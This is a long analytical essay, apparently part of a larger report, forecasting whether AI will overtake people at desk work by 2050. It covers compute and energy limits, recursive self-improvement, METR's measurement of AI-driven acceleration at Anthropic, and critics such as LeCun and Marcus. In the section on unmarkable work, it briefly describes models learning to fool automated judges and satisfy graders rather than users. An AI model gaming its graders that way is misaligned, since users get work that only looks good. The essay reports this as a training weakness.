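Spending on AI training can't keep growing at its present rate until 2050. Suppose the most expensive training run of 2026 costs $1 billion. If costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year, a run in 2032 would cost nearly $2 trillion, and by 2036 it would cost more than the world produces in a year. Investors would stop paying long before then unless AI was already earning enormous sums.

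The supply of chips is also growing more slowly than the training runs. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the computing power of new chips only 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of new chips doubles every year. If that share were 2% today, it would reach 100% in under six years. Companies also need chips to serve customers, so the growth in training compute would have to slow well before that.

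Electricity would run short at about the same time. The largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. Epoch AI says that builders can finish a site of that size in about two years, so adding one more gigawatt is not a serious obstacle. But if a training run draws one gigawatt in 2026, training compute grows fivefold a year, and chips' energy efficiency improves as quickly as their performance per dollar, a run in 2031 would draw about 425 gigawatts, nearly as much as the whole United States uses on average.

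Data may be a less rigid limit. Longterm Wiki cites an Epoch estimate that there are about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of high-quality text, and that developers will have used them all by some point between 2026 and 2032. But developers can also train models on text written by AI and on problems that a program can mark. Epoch's opinion piece suggests that better data, rather than better algorithms, may account for most of the recent gains in efficiency. Good practice material is much harder to produce for work that can't be marked automatically, so a shortage of data might slow AI's progress in management more than in mathematics.

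Epoch expects current trends to continue until 2030. In 2025, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own projections, in which its compute grows at roughly the old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They assume that progress in algorithms depends on having compute for experiments, so the time horizon grows in proportion to compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, the doubling time of the horizon doubles. On OpenAI's projections, AI would then reach one-month tasks at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years. They don't model the possibility that AI could make up for the slower growth in compute by doing its own research.

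Toby Ord expects progress to slow even sooner. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thinks companies were already getting little from bigger runs of next-word training. They turned to reinforcement learning, which they could expand quickly because they had been spending little on it. In February 2026 he thought they could expand it about tenfold before it cost as much as the rest of training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Any further increase would require a larger overall budget.

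Ord (2025) argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that the returns to reinforcement learning are also disappointing, because it helps mostly by letting models think longer before they answer, which makes every answer more expensive. This could be partly offset if models become cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

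Ord expected little slowing in 2026, so this year's rapid progress doesn't count against him. METR's researchers at Anthropic have a different view of 2027. They saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But they changed their minds about possible obstacles several times during the assessment and have little confidence in that conclusion. It should be much clearer who was right by the end of 2027.

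### If growth slows around 2030

A slowdown in the growth of training compute would slow progress and also lower the chance that AI overtakes people in any given year. Suppose some unknown amount of training compute is enough for AI to overtake people at desk work. The chance of reaching that amount in a given year then depends on how far that year's training runs exceed the largest earlier ones.

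If training compute grows fivefold a year, it increases by 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) annually, or 2.8 from 2027 to the end of 2030. If budgets then stop growing and only the chips improve, compute grows by about 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, or 3.5 over the twenty years to 2050. Compute would therefore grow by nearly as many orders of magnitude in the first four years as in the following twenty. If each order of magnitude has a 10% chance of being the one at which AI overtakes humans, the yearly chance is about 7% through 2030 and less than 2% after that.

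This is why some forecasters who think AGI could well arrive by 2030 also think it could take decades if it hasn't arrived by then. They would be wrong to assume that the yearly chance of AGI arriving stays the same until 2050.

The usual reply is that algorithms will keep improving after budgets stop growing. If they become three times as efficient each year, that adds 0.48 orders of magnitude to the annual growth in effective compute. Effective compute would then grow by about 1.18 orders of magnitude a year before 2030 and 0.65 afterwards, so the yearly chance would fall by a little less than half instead of by three-quarters.

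But better algorithms may depend on more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer that language models use today. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 6 times in one small experiment to 26 times in another that used 30 times as much compute. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that gains that seem to come from many inventions may largely be the result of scaling up a few. If so, efficiency gains would slow as growth in compute slows.

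The experiments were tiny by today's standards, so the researchers had to extrapolate over about five orders of magnitude to reach the size of real models. They also left out gains from better data. METR is confident that the recent acceleration at Anthropic didn't come from faster growth in compute, which suggests companies can still find improvements in other ways.

The cautious extrapolation gives a rough idea of how severe a slowdown would have to be to keep AI from reaching year-long tasks by 2050. If the horizon on real tasks doubles every seven months until the end of 2029, about seven of the 13 doublings needed to reach year-long tasks will remain. Tadepalli credits algorithms with 46% of the growth in time horizons, with a range of 31% to 71%. If compute then stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, each doubling would take about 15 months, and AI would reach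 year-long tasks in late 2038. If algorithms account for only 31% of the growth, it would reach them in early 2043.

Whitfill and colleagues make a harsher assumption, that algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth. With flat budgets and steadily improving chips, the length of tasks AI can complete would double about every 28 months and reach one year in mid-2046. For that to happen after 2050 instead, the doubling time after 2029 would have to exceed about 34 months, nearly five times its average since 2019. This could happen if chip improvement also slowed, or if the length of real tasks AI can complete reliably was never doubling every seven months.

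## Can AI speed up its own development?

Most of the projections above assume that algorithms improve at a steady rate. Researchers find these improvements, and AI now does part of their work. If AI gets good enough at that work, each generation could help people build the next one sooner, and projections based on steady growth would give dates that are too late. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left out the possibility that each improvement is harder to find than the last.

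### When the loop sustains itself

Suppose a company has replaced all its researchers with AI. These AI researchers find a way to halve the computation that each of them needs, so the company can run twice as many on the same chips. The doubled workforce then looks for the next halving. If that takes less than twice as much research as the last one, it arrives sooner and progress speeds up, but if it takes more, progress slows down.

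Economists describe this with a number, often written *r*, which is how many times algorithms double in efficiency for each doubling of research effort. In a simple model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. The table shows three doublings in a fully automated company with a fixed stock of chips, assuming the first takes a year.

| *r* | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | First doubling | Second | Third | Total |
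|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 26.5 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 84 months |

When *r* is 2, the waits between doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. Some physical limit would stop the process first, but AI might be enormously better by then. When *r* is 0.5, the fourth doubling alone would take eight years.

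Nobody knows which case applies to AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate *r* by comparing the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort. They take both to have tripled each year, which puts *r* at 1, the borderline. But estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, and *r* would be about 0.8 if efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year and about 2.1 if it grew tenfold.

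AI does only part of the research today, so better algorithms increase research effort by less than they would in a fully automated company. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply *r* by how much AI's capabilities improve with better algorithms, and by how much those capabilities add to research. The product measures the strength of the loop. If it is 0.6, a 1% improvement in algorithms eventually leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%.

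A loop of that strength would eventually make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast as they would without AI's help. But progress would still depend on the company hiring more people and buying more chips, and would slow if the company stopped. Above a strength of 1, each round of improvement is bigger than the last, so progress keeps accelerating even if the company adds no staff or chips. AI can therefore speed up its own development a great deal without starting an intelligence explosion.

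### Experiments and other bottlenecks

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of its models. Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and coding and half on waiting for experiments. If AI made the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the whole project would be only 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would still take half as long as before.

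Better researchers might get around this by choosing more informative experiments or running smaller ones. How much that would help is one of the main disagreements about recursive self-improvement. Two of Cunningham's co-authors tried to measure it from companies' past choices between staff and compute, but their results were inconclusive. AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

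AI may also be much better at improving some parts of a system than others. If running a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls only by about half, and further work on that step saves almost nothing. Other improvements are limited by hardware, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect effects like these to produce "growth spurts", periods when AI progress speeds up, then slows until AI can also help with whatever is holding it back.

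### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic is the best outside evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists METR's data, which included test scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, records of code and about 15 interviews.

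The finding that the pace of progress has roughly doubled rests mainly on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times alongside its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released.

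The result depends on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that METR got only 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals', or that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models. If it underrated them, 1.9 is probably too high. METR also warns that the index covers easily checked tasks, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

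AI progress could also speed up for reasons other than help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Earlier that year, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain the jump in ability with Anthropic's Mythos model.

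METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, and it accepts that causes besides AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI. That estimate is a judgement by people who saw a lot of data, and is much less certain than the finding that scores are rising faster.

Outsiders can't check the judgement because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, and promised Anthropic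 would publish its own analysis within weeks.

His reason is plausible, but it leaves everyone else relying on METR. In METR's favour, it was willing to contradict its host, Anthropic. It said that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These criticisms make deliberate flattery unlikely, but METR could still be honestly mistaken. It says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

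### The companies' own measures

AI companies publish other figures, some of which look far more dramatic than METR's. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reported that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. Anthropic said this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents must still have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that each line of code was as good and concise as before, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

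Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity have risen even faster. In April, they reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

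METR considers the October answers very weak evidence because people put little effort into them, in informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. Employees also have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. An employee may count a report that AI wrote in ten minutes as a day saved, although she would never have spent a day on it. METR showed how unreliable impressions can be in a 2025 experiment in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported that AI made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR warned that respondents struggle to answer such questions accurately.

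The fourfold claim is also stronger than it sounds. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, on a straightforward interpretation, AI would be as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The essay describes this as very unlikely.

Other measures track what AI does rather than how useful people find it. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though it used its own models to rate this. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. They also report that AI generally beats people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but often fails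 at complicated debugging.

This suggests that AI is an extremely useful assistant that can't yet run the research. Anthropic's staff told METR much the same, though METR saw signs that AI would soon do more by itself. Naam's finding that agents at OpenAI and Google were highly reliable only on tasks of about 15 minutes is also consistent with this. OpenAI's small measured speed-up is harder to reconcile with METR's estimate, and may mean that Anthropic is unusual or that the figure for Anthropic is too high.

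### How a speed-up of 1.7 leads to 2027

A rough calculation reproduces the speed-up of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues took from METR's report. Scores are rising 1.9 times as fast, and attributing 80% of the 0.9 increase to AI adds 0.72 to the baseline pace of 1, which gives about 1.7. The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the bottom of METR's plausible range and 2.6 at the top.

They stress that making all progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive. As an invented example, suppose half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from growth in training compute, which AI hasn't sped up. For total progress to be 1.7 times as fast, algorithms have to improve 2.4 times as fast (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7). Now suppose staff and experiments contribute equally to finding algorithms, so quadrupling the staff's productivity only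 doubles the pace. To find algorithms 2.4 times as fast with no extra chips for experiments, the staff would have to be almost six times as productive (2.4² ≈ 5.8).

Lifland and colleagues then extended several trends to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's "research taste", its skill at judging what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
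| Extend staff's self-reported productivity gains exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson that assumes a self-sustaining software loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the full model's simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

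Several of these methods assume part of what is in dispute. Davidson's model gives an early date if better software alone can sustain the loop, but nobody knows whether it can. Self-reported productivity is unreliable for the reasons METR gives. Anthropic's figures for Claude's share of research may rise quickly while AI takes over the easiest work, then level off when only the hardest is left. But most of the simple extrapolations leave out any further speed-up from AI, so their dates would be too late if one occurs.

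In the typical simulation behind the last row, AI matched the median researcher's research taste by September 2026. The dates moved later when the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

In August the model gave less than a 4% chance that the speed-up would reach 1.7 by November. When a measurement is that surprising, the model may be wrong, but so may the measurement. Suppose METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if the true speed-up from AI were 1.7 or more, and 10% of the time if it were smaller. After such a report, someone who began with a 4% chance of a speed-up that large should raise it to only 25%, while someone who began with 20% should raise it to about 67%.

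So the November forecasts depend on whether the group's earlier expectations were reasonable. Mowshowitz thinks they weren't. He points out that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Lifland and colleagues tried to work out why their model had been wrong, but reached no firm conclusion.

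### Is the loop strong enough?

In September, before METR's report came out, Cunningham, who works at METR, and his colleagues concluded that the loop was "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself, though it seemed to be strengthening. They roughly estimated that, for the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on Epoch's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

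They then estimated the actual effect from the most generous figure available, the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still hard to detect. If productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, each point raised it by about 9%, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. That gives the loop a strength of about 0.6. The true figure was probably lower, because the staff's estimate was very likely too high and staff time is only one part of research.

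This doesn't contradict METR, which measured how fast Anthropic was progressing while it was adding staff and chips. In the invented example above, algorithms had to improve 2.4 times as fast to produce the overall speed-up of 1.7. A loop with a strength of just under 0.6 would eventually produce that 2.4-fold increase. The agreement is partly luck, since both numbers rest on rough assumptions, and the loop could be stronger if its full effect hasn't yet appeared. But it shows that METR could be right about the doubling even if the loop is well short of sustaining itself.

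The 9% is also an average over more than a year, but the effect of the latest point matters more. If each point adds 15%, productivity doubles in about five points. Anthropic's staff said their productivity had doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. If the new model is less than five points ahead, the loop would be past the threshold, taking their answers literally. The polls are far too weak to establish that, but the September calculation doesn't rule it out.

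In a second, economic loop, better AI earns more money, which companies spend on chips and data that make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues add the strengths of the two loops, so if the software loop's strength is 0.6, the economic loop would have to supply another 0.4 for the two together to sustain themselves. They haven't estimated the economic loop's strength. It is slower than the software loop because companies have to build data centres and find customers, but the 24 years until 2050 give it a long time to work.

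### What the loop would mean for 2050

If the loop sustained itself at any point in the next ten years, AI would very probably overtake people at desk work before 2050. In the example with *r* at 2, efficiency doubles three times in just over two years. Even if the first doubling took five years, the next two would together take about six, and dozens more would follow in the six years after that if nothing else slowed progress.

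The main exception is what Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration. AI might become excellent at improving algorithms and passing tests that a program can mark, but remain poor at dealing with customers or remembering what it promised them. They consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything. Even so, a company whose AI was excellent at AI research would surely use it to work on those weaknesses, perhaps by looking for ways to learn from far fewer examples. That work could take years and still succeed before 2050.

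A loop that fades could still matter. Suppose *r* is 0.5, but full automation makes research ten times as fast at the start. The first doubling then takes 1.2 months instead of 12, and the next four take 2.4, 4.8, 9.6 and 19.2 months. Algorithms would become 32 times as efficient in just over three years, and then progress would slow sharply. That burst might or might not be enough for AI to overtake people at desk work.

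Even if AI never takes over research, people will still use it to improve algorithms, and companies will still buy better chips. Most of the projections in which AI reaches year-long tasks in the 2030s or 2040s don't require a self-sustaining loop. Forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 depend much more on automation continuing to advance quickly, so its failure to do so would weaken them far more than it would weaken the case for 2050.

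The software loop wouldn't be enough by itself for AI to overtake humans at all work. AI researchers might design an excellent robot electrician within weeks, but somebody would still have to build the factories, make millions of the robots and find out how often their work causes fires.

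## Could progress stall before AI reaches human level?

The projections above assume that more compute and better algorithms will eventually produce AI as good as human experts. Many researchers, including some who helped invent today's methods, think those methods will stop short of that. Their objections are mostly to large language models (LLMs), the text-trained networks behind current systems. Even if they are right about LLMs, AI could still overtake people before 2050 if somebody finds another method that works in the next 23 years.

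### The AAAI panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research in March 2025. According to the think tank Brookings, 76% of the 475 researchers surveyed thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The Decoder reports that 60% thought at least half of the methods needed for human-like thinking would have to be symbolic, meaning that they follow explicit rules.

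The 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. AAAI (2025) let respondents choose which subjects to answer questions about. Only 31% answered the questions on robots and other AI with a body, and 36% answered those for another chapter of the report, *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If about a third answered the questions on AGI, the 76% is a share of roughly 160 people.

Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, which probably affected the result too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University says in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really ‘coming into view’* (Barfield, 2025) that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to go to work for AI companies.

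More importantly, AAAI asked about a method, not a date. A researcher could think scaling alone is very unlikely to work and still expect AGI by 2035 because she expects someone to have a new idea. Many researchers seem to think something like this. Those surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Even the AAAI report's chapter on robots found "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to human-level performance.

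The panel also predates the results of 2026, and nobody has asked its members whether they have changed their minds. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis lends a little support to those who wanted symbolic methods, since Claude wrote it in Lean and ordinary rule-following software checked every step.

### Does AI need a model of the physical world?

The most eminent critic of language models is LeCun, who shared computing's highest prize with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks. In September 2026 he told students in Paris that these models are "not a viable path" to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026).

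LeCun's main argument is that an intelligent system must predict the consequences of its actions before it acts. Someone planning a trip to Paris, for example, thinks first about the flight, then about getting to the airport, and never about individual muscles. In *AI for the Real World*, LeCun told Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of such prediction, because they learn which word comes next rather than how the world changes.

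He supports this by calculating that a four-year-old has seen about as much raw data as a large model has read. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second to the brain, which makes roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a Chinese report on a similar interview, gives his figures for text. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or nearly 10¹⁴ bytes.

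Raw bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child staring at a wall still receives two million bytes a second but learns little from them. People blind from birth become lawyers and programmers without any visual data, though they learn from touch, sound and moving around. Developers also now train leading models on images and on practice with software tools, so an argument against "just training on text" only partly applies to them.

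LeCun's phrase "completely incapable" is also hard to reconcile with the rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that a system can learn only by trying moves and seeing what happens. LeCun could fairly answer that a small grid with a few possible moves is much more like computer code than like a real kitchen, and he has always made an exception for code and mathematics.

His case is stronger for the physical world. In July 2026 he said that language models are "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video from industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). ScienceBlog's *2026 Report* (2026) notes that the kind of AI that wins gold medals in mathematics reads an analogue clock correctly only about half the time. Its comparison to a coin flip is unfair, because a clock can show 720 different times and a guess would almost never be right, but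 the AI is still far worse at this than most ten-year-olds.

LeCun has a commercial interest in an alternative. Brown University (2026) reports that his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion, and Gamble's interview appears to come from one of its investors. AMI trains networks to predict an abstract description of what will happen next instead of every detail. For example, you can predict that a pen balanced on your hand will fall when you let go, but not in which direction. A network trained to predict every pixel wastes computation on such unpredictable details. LeCun says he has worked on this approach for over 15 years and essentially failed for the first ten.

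LeCun's AMI aims to build AI that can reason and plan with human-level intelligence, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong*. So LeCun shares the industry's goal but rejects its method. Anyone who cites him to argue that AI won't overtake humans before 2050 has to believe both that he is right about language models and that his own project will fail.

### Unfamiliar cases

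Marcus has argued for years that neural networks are unreliable in cases unlike those they trained on. In his essay on *AI 2027*, he recalled promises in 2023 to solve hallucinations (false statements that language models make up) within months, and promises in 2012 of driverless cars for everyone by 2017. By 2025, such cars were running in about 10 of the world's 20,000 cities. Rare events are a large part of the problem. A developer can easily record a million hours of ordinary traffic, but hardly any of it will show a mattress falling off a lorry.

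The evidence on hallucinations up to early 2025 is mixed. CFG's *Beyond the AI hype*, a primer for policymakers, reports that when models were tested on summarising a document, the share of summaries with invented content fell from 3.5% for an OpenAI model in late 2023 to 0.8% for a newer one in January 2025. At those rates, the chance that 100 summaries contain no inventions rises from about 3% to 45%. CFG found that hallucinations had not always become rarer on open-ended questions, where the model has no document to rely on, though the best score on one test of truthfulness rose from 58% in 2022 to 91% in January 2025. Brookings reported that OpenAI's reasoning systems of the time hallucinated more than their predecessors.

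OpenAI's agents still fail at many of the company's research tasks, so Marcus is right that reliability remains a serious weakness. But their success rate rose quickly during 2026, and unreliability doesn't look like a permanent limit.

Driverless cars are probably the sceptics' best example, because the industry missed its target dates by so much. They now carry paying passengers, though only in some cities. If desk work follows the same course and AI reaches expert level 15 years after the enthusiasts' date of 2030, it will do so in 2045, still before 2050.

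### Learning on the job

A new bookkeeper is not very useful in her first week, but after six months she knows which supplier sends every invoice twice and which manager has to approve travel. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once developers release it. It can use the text it is given and write notes for later, but without those it retains nothing from earlier tasks.

Developers could keep adjusting the parameters as the system works, but training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned before. Researchers have worked on this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, for decades. *AI 2027* predicted a model that never really stops learning for January 2027, and Marcus objected that this assumed a full solution to a longstanding problem.

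In a June 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI would be slow to replace office workers. He compared teaching AI a job to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake, and giving written notes to the next student, who has to play without any practice. He thought no set of notes would be good enough. Yet he gave an even chance that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. If that takes three times as long as he estimated, it would still happen by about 2046.

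AI also has an advantage over people because its copies can share what they learn. If a company retrains its model every few months on the records of a million working copies, every copy starts with more experience than anyone could gain in a lifetime. The model would learn how bookkeeping usually goes wrong, but not much about one firm's suppliers, and many clients would refuse to share their records. To know a single firm well, it would still need either very good notes or a way to stop forgetting.

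### Work that a program can't mark

The objection that best fits the record so far is that AI improves quickly only where its work is easy to score. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scored well. If a model writes 16 solutions to an equation and four are right, the steps in those four become more likely. Over many thousands of problems, the model picks up useful habits, such as checking a result by a second method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this kind of training raised a model's score on an American school mathematics competition from about 16% to over 70%.

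Now suppose the task is to write a business plan, and a human or AI judge decides which plans are good. Out of 100 plans, 10 are good. The judge approves 90% of the good plans, but also 20% of the bad ones. That makes 9 good plans and 18 bad ones, so two-thirds of the plans that training reinforces are bad. The model also learns to produce more of whatever fooled the judge. This may be why users find GPT-6.2 Astra very good at satisfying automatic graders but poor at working out what users want.

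Whether the business actually succeeds would be a more accurate score than the judge's opinion. But finding out takes years, each attempt is very expensive, and nobody can go back and try 15 other plans on the same customers.

Mathematics and programming have none of these difficulties. A proof checker or a set of tests can check an answer within minutes, and a wrong answer harms nobody. Marcus adds that companies can generate endless new problems because they know how to check the answers. Nobody can generate problems with checkable answers about the effects of a 30% tariff or about a drone war between India and Pakistan.

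LeCun instead thinks these two fields moved first because reasoning in them consists of manipulating symbols. If he is right, automatic scoring won't help language models much elsewhere. If scoring is the reason, AI should improve fast at anything that can be scored automatically, whether or not it involves symbols. In the 2010s, networks without any language learned to play Atari games from only the pixels on the screen and the score. That favours the scoring explanation, though a video game is also much easier to repeat than a day's work.

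Training a model on tasks that a program can mark may not improve its work on tasks that a program can't mark. In 2025 Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 models that developers had trained to reason, and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not carried their gains over to other fields. But when the researchers trained one model on mathematics alone, reinforcement learning improved its results in other fields too, while training it to copy worked solutions often made those results worse. The tests in the other fields were also scored, so even the better result is only weak evidence about work such as managing staff.

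Alexander is more optimistic. He argues that the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training, and that they are better at "fuzzy" skills too, such as managing their own work. But like the correlations among benchmark scores, this may only reflect more training of every kind, so it can't show how much the mathematics helped.

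In METR's November tests, however, models that could finish a week's worth of software work were still poor at designing tests and judging arguments. The combined evidence suggests that some skill carries over, but not enough for AI to improve at judgement as fast as at proofs.

Companies are trying to find ways to score more kinds of work. An expert can write a checklist for a legal memo, and a second model can mark the memo against it. Developers can build a simulated office with invented customers, or ask the model to forecast events that have already happened but are too recent to be in its training data. All of these methods take more work than checking a sum, and a model can learn to exploit their weaknesses. But many jobs that look impossible to mark include a lot of tasks that can be marked. For example, a program can check whether an office manager paid everyone the right amount,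 even if it can't judge her hiring decisions.

People also learn from limited feedback. A manager may make a few hundred important decisions in a career and often never finds out which were mistakes, yet some managers become very good. So it must be possible to learn such work without millions of scored attempts. Nobody knows how to build a machine that does this, which is probably the best technical reason to expect AI to take years longer to master desk work than mathematics. But it is a reason to doubt that AI will overtake humans before 2050 only if there is also reason to think the lag will last more than two decades.

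### Claimed proofs of impossibility

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to prove that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. A problem is intractable when the computing time it needs grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer could solve large cases.

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect examples of situations and of what people did in them. She has to find a program, within a length limit, that acts as a person might noticeably more often than chance would. According to the proof, any practical method for doing this would also solve a puzzle known to be intractable. The puzzle is to decide whether a short program can predict some data perfectly, given a guarantee that otherwise no short program can do noticeably better than guessing.

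Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. The puzzle is hard because the data could be almost anything, including the output of a code designed to look random. Human behaviour is much more regular. Chess players, for example, nearly always follow the rules. Guerzhoy also points out that the same proof, with the labels changed, would show that computers can't learn to recognise photographs or even to tell light pictures from dark ones, though they can do both.

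Repairing the proof would require a mathematical definition of human behaviour. The proof would also have to account for the fact that a learning method suited to one kind of data can succeed where a blind search would fail. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is possible. But even a repaired proof might not matter to whether AI overtakes humans before 2050, since AI can do a tax return as well as an accountant without behaving like a human.

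Other arguments use Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies a result of this kind to language models, but concedes that human reasoning has the same limit if it too is a finite formal system. If people do share the limit, it gives no reason to think that machines can't overtake them.

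Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that the human mind is a complex system, far more complex than the weather, and that nobody can write equations that predict such a system well. Computers can only run mathematical models, so in their view a computer can never match human intelligence. They may be right that nobody will simulate a brain accurately, but chess programs beat grandmasters without simulating their brains. For the argument to bear on 2050, they would have to show that ordinary jobs need the parts of the mind that mathematics can't capture. They also thought that machines would never master human language. ChatGPT, released a few months after the book, may not meet their standard of mastery, but it has proved good enough for a great deal of paid work.

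### Earlier predictions of a stall

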